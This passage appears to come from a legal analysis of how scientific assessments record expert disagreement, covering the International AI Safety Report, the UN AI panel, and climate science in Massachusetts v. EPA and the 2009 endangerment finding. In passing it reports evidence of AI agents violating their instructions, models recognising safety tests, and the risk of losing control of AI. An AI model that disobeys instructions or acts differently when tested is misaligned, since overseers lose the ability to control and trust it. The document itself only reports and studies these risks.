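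The most direct test would compare people trying to develop a weapon with and without AI. Researchers who ran or published such a study might violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, and the results themselves could be dangerous. A government that waited for conclusive evidence might therefore never get it unless an attack occurred.

AI companies have had to make decisions despite this gap. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI described its decision as a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". These decisions are some evidence that the concern is serious, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, but a company may also add them to look responsible.

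Economists who study jobs have far more data, but the results are mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Others found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen among younger workers but held steady or grown among older ones. On one online freelancing platform, the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming had risen by 24%.

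The bigger dispute is about the future. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, and others expect much lower wages and employment. Bengio and colleagues attribute many of these differences to whether economists assume AI will eventually perform nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. This explanation is more informative than their two sentences on loss of control, because a reader with a view on that assumption can tell which economists to take more seriously.

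"Experts disagree" can therefore mean that nobody knows the effect of something that is already happening, that the decisive experiment would be illegal, or that economists make different assumptions about the future. With loss of control, it means nobody has observed the event and some experts doubt it could occur. A lawyer who treated the four disputes as equivalent would probably understate the evidence on cyberattacks and overstate the evidence on loss of control.

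### Likelihood without a fixed scale

Neither full edition uses calibrated language like the IPCC's. Both use ordinary words such as "likely", "plausible" and "strong evidence", without attaching percentages to them.

In a table in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They explain that AI systems can do the work and that several sources report attackers using them for it. But a reader cannot tell whether "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, as it does in an IPCC report, or just expresses a strong impression. They also don't rate the quality of the evidence separately.

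A fixed scale would have added little to the statements on loss of control, which would almost certainly get no confidence level under the IPCC's rules. It would have been more useful for the statements on cyberattacks and jobs.

In 2026 the writers added scenarios and forecasts to give policymakers a more specific idea of what might happen. They worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on four scenarios for AI in 2030:

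- Progress stalls, and AI systems still need substantial human help and are unreliable on longer tasks.
- Progress slows, and AI systems resemble useful assistants.
- Progress continues, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive work.

The writers call all four scenarios plausible and assign them no probabilities. The scenarios vary so widely that supporters and opponents of almost any AI law could find one that supports their position.

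The forecasts are narrower and more useful. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median answer of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a good record of prediction, gave 8%, but raised this to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

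This is a much better way to record a disagreement. Readers can see which groups answered, what they were forecasting and how far apart they were, and that the superforecasters' doubts had a lot to do with whether AI would become good at research. A policymaker might reasonably care more that neither group considered the event negligible than about the difference between 8% and 20%. The section on loss of control has no comparable figures.

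### How the wording changed

The writers have revised their summary of expert opinion on loss of control in each edition.

| Edition | Views recorded | Main explanation for the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Implausible; likely; or low-likelihood but worth considering because of its severity | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or modest-likelihood but worth attention because of its severity | Mixed evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate |
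| February 2026 | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because of its severity | Different expectations about capabilities, propensities and deployment |

The International AI Safety Report changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in 2025 and merged the two groups of worried experts in 2026. The latest section therefore no longer records that some experts think loss of control is likely. The writers may only have wanted a shorter sentence, and they do not report that those experts changed their minds. Still, a lawyer seeking evidence that serious scientists consider the outcome probable would do better with the older text.

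The 2025 edition also contains a conditional finding that the 2026 section lacks. Bengio and the other contributors wrote that AI is unlikely to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out. Experts who disagree about the speed of progress could all accept this finding, and a government can see from it what to watch.

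In 2024 the writers were more candid about the limits of expert opinion, which they said can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research". They also pointed out that a statement signed by several hundred AI researchers, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, did not explicitly mention loss of control.

The interim report also had a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus within the advisory panel and let members record any remaining objections. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, did so, objecting that the tone was too negative and that the report lacked material on human rights assessments. Seoighe feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such page. Its absence may matter little, since Seoighe did not dispute any scientific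 finding, but a named objection with reasons is more useful than a general remark that contributors differ.

On other risks, the wording changed as evidence came in. The 2024 report found no strong evidence that AI systems of the time posed a biological weapons risk, and no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. Less than two years later, companies could not rule out the biological weapons risk and had reported a largely automated intrusion. The 2024 report also described scenarios of a dramatic fall in demand for human labour as "relatively fringe" among economists, while the 2026 report presented much the same prediction as one side of a debate.

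By comparison, expert opinion on loss of control appears to have changed little, although researchers now have many more experiments to debate. This suggests that the dispute depends heavily on assumptions about future systems, which experiments on current systems cannot settle.

### How quickly the text dates

Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach. The October 2025 update was meant to keep the report current between full editions by covering new capabilities and their implications.

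The February 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and that the length of tasks they could complete had doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, agents would manage tasks lasting several days by 2030. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

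The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) already gave a shorter doubling time of four to seven months and described growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions.

These developments bear directly on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause it, partly because they could not operate autonomously for long. The conclusion may still be correct, but anyone who cites it now needs newer evidence. An agency that relied on the February text might be safe, since courts usually consider only the administrative record. A legislature passing a law in 2027 would have less excuse for relying on it.

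### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty governments face when evidence emerges slowly. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules and then find them hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur first. The 2025 edition adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

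The dilemma arises partly because AI changes so fast. Developers improve their best systems from month to month, while researchers need time to design, carry out and publish a study, and a major law can take years. A government that had read the 2024 interim report and decided to wait for strong evidence on AI and cyberattacks would have got it only after attackers had started using the technology.

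Another cause is that companies keep much of the evidence to themselves, including what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that waits for better public evidence may therefore be waiting for information that companies don't have to publish.

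A government or company can make the dilemma less severe by deciding in advance that certain evidence, such as a model passing a test of dangerous knowledge, will trigger certain safeguards. Or it can require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, which shifts the burden of proof. Both approaches depend on good tests, which are harder to design when models recognise them.

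A sceptic could fairly object that the same dilemma exists for any new technology, and that it could justify regulation on almost no evidence. The International AI Safety Report does not claim that the dilemma favours early action, and it describes the risks of acting too soon as well as too late. No scientific assessment can settle how to weigh those risks, because that depends on how much a society fears an irreversible disaster compared with a burdensome or useless law.

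### The American withdrawal

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the 2024 and 2025 reports. The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated members in 2026, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to support the new edition.

The US government's reasons for the withdrawal are unclear. The decision fits a wider policy, since President Donald Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also opposed letting international bodies create rules for governing AI. But the International AI Safety Report neither contains nor recommends rules, so this objection does not fully explain the withdrawal.

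This probably had little effect on the text. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and other American universities still helped to write it, and American companies reviewed it.

The effect in court may also be modest. The US government approved IPCC summaries line by line, but it never approved any edition of the AI report, so it had no concession to withdraw. A state defending an AI law can no longer make the simple argument that the federal government nominated one of the people who checked the latest text, and its opponent can now argue that the country with most of the leading AI companies chose to stay out.

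### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy. The panel's 40 members, two of them from the United States, do not represent their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

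Several other members have worked on the International AI Safety Report. Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 edition, Balaraman Ravindran sat on its advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers in 2026. A lawyer should therefore be careful about saying that the two assessments independently confirm each other.

The preliminary report of July 2026 handles disagreement differently. According to its disclaimer, the content represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

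In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. The summary does not mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible, so someone who read only those pages would not learn of the dispute.

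This supports the criticism that the panel played down dissent, which it has a mandate to document. In the panel's defence, its claims are narrower than a prediction that people will lose control of AI. A scientist who thinks human extinction implausible could still agree that nobody can guarantee how an AI agent will behave. The panel also calls the report preliminary and plans to update it during the year, with separate briefs on particular subjects.

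Findings that most of a 40-member panel accepts could be more useful to a court than a description of two camps. But the disclaimer does not identify who disagreed or with what, so an opposing lawyer could suggest that members doubted whichever sentence mattered most to the case. The state could not easily show otherwise. The panel could have avoided this by letting members record objections, as Seoighe did in 2024.

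The panel can also be criticised for how it discloses interests. The list at the front gives each member's country but no employer, whereas the International AI Safety Report names an institution for most of its contributors. The panel can reply that its members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent any organisation, but a court weighing their opinions might also want to know who pays them and whether they own shares in AI companies. A list of employers would answer only part of that question, so the International AI Safety Report does only somewhat better.

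## Massachusetts v. EPA: two readings of one report on uncertain science

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), both sides relied on the same short assessment, the National Research Council's *Climate Change Science* (2001), which a committee of scientists had written for the White House. EPA quoted the committee's caveats as grounds for not regulating greenhouse gases. The states that sued the agency cited the harms the committee had described. The justices had to decide how uncertain the science must be before an agency may refuse to regulate on that ground.

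### The petition and the report

On 20 October 1999, nineteen private organisations asked EPA to limit emissions of carbon dioxide and three other greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA "shall" set standards for new vehicles if, in its Administrator's judgment, their emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. The petitioners cited statements by the IPCC and by EPA itself about the effects of climate change. They argued that the Act lets EPA regulate as a precaution, without proof of actual harm.

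They had good support for this in the Act's history. The 1970 version covered pollution "which endangers" the public. Congress loosened the wording in 1977 to endorse *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a decision about leaded petrol. In that case the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had allowed EPA to act while "less than certain" that harm would otherwise follow.

EPA invited comments on the petition in January 2001 and received almost 50,000, most of them short emails of support. That May, before the comment period closed, the White House asked the National Academies where climate science was most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its full reports. The White House wanted an answer in less than a month.

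The National Research Council, which carries out the Academies' studies, appointed eleven scientists, who met for two days in California. Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, chaired the committee, which included James Hansen of NASA, who had been warning about global warming since the 1980s, and Richard Lindzen of MIT, a prominent sceptic. To meet the deadline, the committee gave few references and mostly stated its own consensus judgments, which outside experts then reviewed.

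The National Research Council committee wrote in the first paragraph of their report that greenhouse gases from human activities were causing temperatures to rise. They judged the changes of recent decades "likely mostly due to human activities", but could not rule out that natural variability explained a significant part. They also thought that the IPCC had accurately reflected scientific opinion when it concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. On the IPCC's 2001 scale, "likely" meant a 66% to 90% chance.

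The committee gave three reasons for the remaining doubt. The climate varies a good deal on its own over decades and centuries, models might not reproduce that variation well, and scientists could reconstruct the temperatures of the past thousand years only from indirect evidence such as tree rings. The committee wrote on page 17 that a causal link between the build-up of greenhouse gases and the climate changes observed in the 20th century "cannot be unequivocally established".

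This is consistent with the first paragraph, because a chance of two in three, or even nine in ten, is not unequivocal. But readers could draw very different conclusions from the two passages. The trade publication edie reported in *Bush's requested climate change review confirms risks from global warming* that the committee had left President George W. Bush "little room for complacency". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told its readers that uncertainties in the science put human causation in doubt.

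The committee also answered the White House's question about the IPCC. It admired the full report on the physical science, but found that the Summary for Policymakers put less emphasis on the basis for uncertainty and more on areas of major concern. The IPCC's American authors assured the committee that nobody had changed the summary without the lead authors' consent, and that most of the changes had little effect.

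### EPA's refusal

EPA rejected the petition in September 2003, in a notice titled *Control of Emissions From New Highway Vehicles and Engines*. Its main ground was that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to address climate change and that greenhouse gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act. EPA reached this conclusion because Congress had discussed climate change many times and had always chosen research over regulation.

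EPA also argued that regulation would be unwise "at this time" even if the Act allowed it. It relied for the science on what it called the National Research Council's "objective and independent assessment". The agency accepted that human activities were increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that the planet was warming. It then quoted the passage from page 17, misprinting "causal linkage" as "casual linkage". It also quoted the committee's warning that estimates of future warming were "tentative" and its remark that scientists' understanding of how climate affects health was "in its infancy".

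EPA did not quote the sentence in the first paragraph that attributed recent changes mostly to human activities. It also did not mention the committee's view that global warming "could well have serious adverse societal and ecological impacts" by 2100, which is close to the test in the Act.

The other reasons were about policy. EPA thought it inefficient to regulate vehicles separately from other sources of greenhouse gases. President Bush preferred voluntary measures and further research. EPA also feared that American limits would make it harder to persuade developing countries to control their own emissions.

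### The appeals judges and the scientists' brief

Twelve states, led by Massachusetts, and several local governments joined environmental groups in challenging the refusal. They lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2005 by two votes to one, and each judge wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Raymond Randolph thought the Administrator's "judgment" could take into account the kind of policy considerations that influence Congress, as well as scientific evidence. On that view, EPA could reasonably refuse to regulate because of scientific uncertainty combined with its concerns about other countries. Judge David Tatel dissented because he believed that the Act covered greenhouse gases and that EPA's policy concerns did not excuse its refusal.

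Judge David Sentelle cast the deciding vote without taking a position on the science. He thought the challengers had no right to sue, because global warming harms humanity at large and they had not shown a particular injury to themselves. When his colleagues decided the case anyway, he voted for Randolph's result because it was closest to the one he wanted. EPA therefore won, but only Randolph had reasoned that uncertainty helped to justify its refusal.

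In August 2006 eighteen climate scientists submitted a brief to the Supreme Court supporting the states. Six of them, including Hansen, had served on the eleven-member committee that wrote the 2001 report, so a majority of the committee told the justices that EPA had misread it.

Battisti, Easterling and colleagues argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae Climate Scientists* that EPA had quoted the report's statements about uncertainty and ignored those about what scientists knew. They said the agency listed rising greenhouse gas concentrations and rising temperatures as separate facts but omitted the committee's conclusion that the first was causing the second. They compared this to summarising Newton's account of falling apples and moving planets without mentioning gravity.

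They also objected to a quotation in Randolph's opinion. The committee had written that nobody could unequivocally establish a link between the build-up of greenhouse gases and the changes *observed during the 20th century*. Randolph left out the words about observed changes, so the sentence appeared to cast doubt on whether greenhouse gases warm the planet at all. Scientists were virtually certain that they do, but were unsure how much of the warming so far was natural.

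Battisti and colleagues also argued that no scientist can establish anything about the climate unequivocally, just as no doctor can prove with absolute certainty that smoking causes cancer. If EPA could wait for certainty, it would never have to act. They added that estimates can be wrong in either direction. The committee had said its estimates of warming were subject to adjustment "either upward or downward", and EPA quoted those words but treated uncertainty only as a reason to wait.

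Lead was their example of an estimate that proved too low. EPA began to phase lead out of petrol in 1973, when scientists disagreed about whether exhaust fumes were a significant source of the lead in people's blood. Average blood lead levels fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.3 in 1993. Later research found that adults with the earlier average level had a death rate more than 40% higher than those with the later one. Nobody could have shown this in 1973, partly because the whole population had high levels, so researchers had no one with low levels to compare them with.

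The brief was persuasive about the omission, but it was also advocacy. EPA had not suppressed the idea of a link entirely, since it quoted a sentence in which the committee called the size of the observed warming "suggestive" of one. The scientists also wrote that the committee had "unambiguously stated" that it was virtually certain that human emissions change the climate, but in its summary of recent changes the committee went no further than "likely mostly". The scientists' stronger phrase fits the basic physics better than it fits the 20th-century record.

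### What the Supreme Court used the science for

The Supreme Court ruled against EPA on 2 April 2007 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Kennedy, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. The Court did not "adopt" the findings of the IPCC, although people sometimes say it did. This matters to anyone who wants to use the decision as a precedent for relying on scientific assessments.

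Stevens cited the IPCC almost entirely as history. In describing how understanding of the climate had developed, he quoted its 1990 conclusion that emissions would cause additional warming and its 1995 conclusion that there was "a discernible human influence on global climate". He used these reports to explain why governments had negotiated the climate treaties of 1992 and 1997. In footnotes, he took figures on past levels of carbon dioxide from the IPCC's 2001 reports. He did not cite the IPCC's new report on the physical science, whose summary had come out two months before the Court ruled. Citing it would have been odd, because the Court was reviewing a decision that EPA made in 2003.

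Scientific evidence mattered more to the question of standing, whether the challengers were entitled to sue. A party must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant, and that a ruling in its favour would probably help. The majority relaxed these requirements somewhat, because Congress had given people a right to challenge EPA's refusals and because Massachusetts was a state protecting its own territory.

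The U.S. Supreme Court cited the National Research Council's report, which the EPA had praised, as evidence of injury. Stevens noted that the committee had already identified retreating glaciers, shrinking snow cover and faster sea-level rise. The states argued that these changes were only early signs of the damage to come. For the effect on Massachusetts, the majority relied on sworn declarations, especially one in which the climate scientist Michael MacCracken put the 20th-century rise in global sea level at 10 to 20 cm. Massachusetts owned much of its coast, and one state official expected it to lose a significant part of that property, either permanently or temporarily during storms.

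MacCracken also supplied figures for causation. The American transport sector emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. If it had been a country, it would have ranked third, behind the European Union and China. Stevens reasoned that limits on new vehicles would slow the growth of global emissions whatever China and India did, and that a partial remedy was enough.

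EPA had not contested the declarations or disputed that human emissions contribute to global warming. Stevens qualified his conclusion with the phrase "at least according to petitioners' uncontested affidavits". He added, "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real." He wrote this when discussing who may sue, so it does not establish how much evidence a regulator needs, even if it would appeal to a government worried about an unlikely disaster.

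Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, examined the same declarations much more sceptically. He pointed out that sinking land had also contributed to the rising sea level in Boston. One expert expected the sea to rise by 20 to 70 cm by 2100, but another had mapped the threatened coast with a computer model whose error averaged about 30 cm and reached 70 cm, so the error could be as large as the predicted rise. Roberts also calculated that rules for new vehicles would affect only a fraction of 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and called the link to lost land in Massachusetts "pure conjecture".

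Some of these criticisms were fair. The majority could overlook them largely because EPA had not raised its own evidence against the declarations.

The majority did not decide whether greenhouse gases endanger anyone. Stevens wrote that "we need not and do not reach the question" of whether EPA had to make an endangerment finding when it reconsidered the petition. EPA made one in 2009, based on its own record and reasoning.

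The syllabus, a summary that a court official prepares and that is not part of the opinion, may have contributed to the mistaken belief that the Court ruled on the science. It attributes the most serious predictions to the government's own assessment and "a strong consensus among qualified experts". In the opinion, Stevens writes that MacCracken reported this consensus and that the states alleged it. Some of Stevens's own phrases also encouraged the belief, since he called the harms of climate change "serious and well recognized" and referred to "substances that are putting the global climate out of kilter". He clearly found the science convincing, but he did not need it to be right to rule against EPA.

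### When uncertainty excuses an agency

The majority readily rejected EPA's main argument, that it had no power to regulate carbon dioxide. Congress had defined "air pollutant" to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air, and carbon dioxide is such a substance.

On the alternative argument, Stevens held that the Administrator's "judgment" had to concern endangerment, as the Act required. The word was not, he wrote, a "roving license to ignore the statutory text". Voluntary programmes and negotiations with developing countries might be good reasons for a particular climate policy, but they have no bearing on endangerment.

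EPA therefore had to regulate greenhouse gases if it found that they endanger the public. It could avoid regulating only by finding that they do not, or by giving a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. The U.S. Supreme Court held that uncertainty could justify not deciding only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment" about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, and that EPA then "must say so." EPA's preference not to regulate because of "some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant.

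The test is whether the uncertainty prevents the agency from making a judgment. Suppose scientists think there is an 80% chance that a chemical causes cancer, but disagree about whether it causes a hundred cases a year or ten thousand. Despite this large uncertainty, an official can still judge that the chemical may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health. If scientists instead have only one small study and no idea whether its result was a fluke, the official may be unable to judge.

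Stevens was not entirely consistent about what EPA had to judge. He first referred to whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, which EPA had more or less conceded. A few lines later he wrote that the statutory question was "whether sufficient information exists to make an endangerment finding". That question is harder, because an agency could be confident that a gas warms the planet but unsure whether the warming will hurt people, and the committee had reported more doubt about health than about temperature.

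The committee's report suited this test because it contained a graded conclusion alongside the caveats. EPA could disagree with "likely mostly due to human activities", but it could not plausibly claim that the scientists had given it no basis for a judgment. If the eleven members had written only that some of them blamed human activities and others blamed natural variation, the agency would have had a better case that it could not decide. It might still have lost, since EPA had restricted lead in the 1970s without a scientific consensus, and Congress had amended the Act to endorse such decisions.

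The "profound uncertainty" test is an interpretation of the Clean Air Act. It prevents an agency from citing ordinary uncertainty to avoid a question that Congress told it to answer. A state legislature considering an AI law has no such instruction to follow.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), agreed with Roberts that the states had no standing. He also argued that EPA should have won even if they had standing. The other three dissenters joined his opinion, so the Court split 5–4 on the science as well as on standing.

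Scalia began with the text of the Act, which requires EPA to regulate once the Administrator has made a judgment but does not require the Administrator to make one whenever somebody files a petition. He wrote that Congress knows how to impose such a duty, and cited a job-training law that required an official to rule on complaints within 120 days. He was willing to assume that an agency needs a reasonable basis for putting off a decision. But because the Act does not specify which reasons count, he thought EPA could consider foreign policy and the President's other programmes, as agencies normally do.

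He then argued that EPA should win even under the majority's test, because it had described profound uncertainty "at great length". To show this, he reproduced nearly all of the agency's discussion of the National Research Council report, with the "casual linkage" corrected. The discussion covered the lack of proof of causation, the limits of the models, the tentative predictions and the poor understanding of health effects. He concluded, "I simply cannot conceive of what else the Court would like EPA to say."

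Scalia also defended EPA's view that greenhouse gases are not air pollutants. Congress had defined an air pollutant as an "air pollution agent", including any substance that enters the air. Scalia argued that a substance had to pollute the air as well as enter it, just as the phrase "any American automobile, including any truck or minivan" does not cover a foreign minivan. Air pollution, in his view, ordinarily means dirty air near the ground. If entering the air were enough, he wrote, everything airborne would qualify, "from Frisbees to flatulence". He thought EPA's reading was at least reasonable, so the Court should have deferred to it under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent on ambiguous laws.

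Scalia's argument about the duty to decide is his hardest to answer. The majority identified no words in the Act that require EPA to make a judgment in response to a petition, and the Act sets no deadline for one. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote that EPA "shall" regulate dangerous pollutants. That command would mean little if the agency could avoid it indefinitely by declining to consider whether a pollutant is dangerous. Stevens also left EPA more room than Scalia acknowledged, because he accepted a reasonable explanation of why the agency "will not" decide as well as why it cannot. But he rejected every policy reason EPA had offered, and it is hard to think of one he would have accepted.

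Scalia's use of the science is less convincing. The long passage describes many uncertainties, but EPA never wrote that they prevented it from judging whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. It wrote that standards for vehicles would not be "effective or appropriate" at this time, which is a conclusion about policy. Stevens made this point. EPA had also agreed with President Bush that "we must address the issue of global climate change", which is hard to reconcile with being unable to tell whether there was a problem.

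Scalia quoted EPA's summary and so also repeated its omissions. His dissent includes the sentence from page 17 but not the one from page 1, although the climate scientists had complained about that omission in a brief that had been before the Court for seven months. Someone who read only the dissent would not learn that the committee thought recent changes were likely mostly due to human activities.

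Scalia mocked the requirement to declare that uncertainty was profound as an "essay requirement", understandably, since EPA might appear to have lost for omitting one sentence. But that sentence would have been difficult to defend. If EPA had declared that it could not form a reasoned judgment, the states could have sued again, and the agency would have had to reconcile its declaration with the first page of the report it called objective. The majority's requirement made officials take responsibility for a scientific claim that others could check.

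Part of Scalia's legal argument would be weaker today because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but his closing point does not depend on that precedent. He wrote that the Court's alarm over global warming "may or may not be justified" but should not affect a routine dispute about an agency's powers. The majority could have accepted that principle. The two sides disagreed about whether EPA had answered the question Congress asked, and a justice who doubted the danger of climate change could still have agreed with Stevens that it had not.

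### American Electric Power v. Connecticut

The Court returned to climate change four years later, in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five large electricity producers, claiming that their carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance. The plaintiffs wanted a federal judge to cap the emissions and lower the cap each year.

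All eight justices who took part ruled against them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained that the Clean Air Act, as the Court had interpreted it in 2007, gave this job to EPA, so judges could not set limits under federal common law. She also thought an agency was better suited to the work, because judges cannot commission scientific studies or assemble a group of experts to advise them and have to rely on the evidence the parties bring.

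Ginsburg summarised EPA's findings on the dangers of climate change, and in a footnote referred readers to a magazine profile of the physicist Freeman Dyson for an opposing view. She cautioned that the Court "endorses no particular view" of the complicated issues about carbon dioxide and the climate. A magazine profile is weak evidence against years of scientific assessment, but Ginsburg was not weighing the two, because the case did not require her to decide who was right. She had been one of the five justices in the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and evidently did not think that decision had settled the science.

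## The 2009 endangerment finding and its defence in the D.C. Circuit

The Supreme Court's 2007 decision left EPA to determine whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, or to explain why it could not. In December 2009, EPA Administrator Lisa Jackson found that they do. She relied mainly on scientific assessments, including the IPCC's, and industry groups and several states challenged that reliance in court. The D.C. Circuit's 2012 decision is probably the fullest discussion by American judges of how an agency may use such assessments.

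### What "endanger" means

The legal test came out of a dispute about lead in petrol. Companies had added lead to petrol since 1923, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children swallowed flakes of old lead paint. Lead in the blood does the same damage whatever its source, so researchers could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes.

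EPA tried to identify a safe level of lead in the air, gave up, and then considered how much lead from exhaust added to people's total exposure. In 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages over five years. At the time, the Clean Air Act allowed EPA to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Refiners and additive makers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

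The challengers in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit and then lost, five to four, before the full court. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town yet leave it unscathed. Danger, he explained, combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a lesser one may be enough. For example, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths might count as a danger, as might a 90% chance of 1,000 deaths.

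Wright drew on a case about a mining company that was dumping waste into Lake Superior, from which nearby towns took their drinking water. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, and the judges in that case called the idea that swallowing them causes cancer an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". They held that this was enough to require the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote.

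He also treated endangerment as partly a policy question, on which an agency must give good reasons but need not make the kind of factual findings a trial court makes. According to the legal journal ELR, the close vote and the long opinions on both sides showed how much trouble judges still had reviewing decisions about the future.

When Congress changed the wording in 1977 to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", it described the new test as a "middle road" between demanding nearly impossible proof from EPA and making polluters prove that their emissions were safe. EPA therefore still has to make the case for regulating.

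In EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009), Jackson read the test as allowing her to find endangerment from an unlikely but catastrophic harm, as long as she avoided "speculative inquiries". In her view, even a low probability that greenhouse gases would make hurricanes more destructive was enough to show that coastal communities were in danger. Such a test would be useful to any regulator concerned about rare disasters, but it comes from the wording of one statute.

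### From assessments to a finding

EPA's staff began work in 2007 on a technical support document for the Administrator. It summarised the major assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research. The staff published drafts in 2008 and 2009 and revised them in response to comments.

EPA received more than 380,000 comments on the finding it proposed in April 2009. About 370,000 came from mass mailing campaigns, and roughly two-thirds of those supported EPA. The other 11,000 or so raised a wide range of scientific and legal points, which EPA answered in 11 volumes.

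Jackson said she placed "primary and significant weight" on the assessments because they addressed the questions she had to answer, were recent, covered every step from emissions to possible harm, and had gone through more review than any individual study. EPA also read studies that the assessments had not considered, mainly to see whether any would change its conclusions, and decided that none did.

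Some commenters wanted EPA to assess the underlying research itself. The agency replied that a new assessment would have to give weight to the same reports, and that its scientists had already contributed to them. EPA had led work on three of the Global Change Research Program's reports and had helped approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on impacts. It argued that the assessments "essentially represent the U.S. government's view" of the science.

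European judges have also held governments to the IPCC summaries they approved. Here, EPA cited the U.S. government's approval to support its own decision. The argument is reasonable, but EPA had helped to write the reports, so they were a less independent check on its thinking than the number of reviewers might suggest.

Scientists estimated how likely and how severe the effects of greenhouse gases would be, but Jackson had to decide whether the gases met the test in the Clean Air Act. She found the clearest evidence of danger to public welfare in the effects on water supplies and coasts, and considered the evidence on smog strong. She put less weight on allergies and on diseases spread by insects and other carriers, because the science was more uncertain. She accepted that some crops might benefit in the next few decades and that milder winters would prevent some deaths, but concluded that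 the risks together amounted to danger.

Jackson declined to consider how far people might adapt to climate change or reduce emissions. Commenters objected that she was describing an imaginary future, since people would build sea walls. EPA conceded that its approach might not reflect what would happen, but said the question was how serious the problem would be if nobody dealt with it. The statute would be hard to administer otherwise, because an agency could call almost any pollutant safe by assuming that somebody would solve the problem.

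The Act also required Jackson to decide whether new vehicles contribute to the pollution. The types of vehicle it covers produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23% of American emissions, and she considered either figure enough to count as a contribution.

### One sentence on its way to court

The finding depended heavily on a sentence in the IPCC's 2007 report about the cause of recent warming. EPA's support document and the finding itself both repeated the sentence almost word for word, and the D.C. Circuit then paraphrased it.

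| Document | What needs explaining | What is "very likely" the cause |
|---|---|---|
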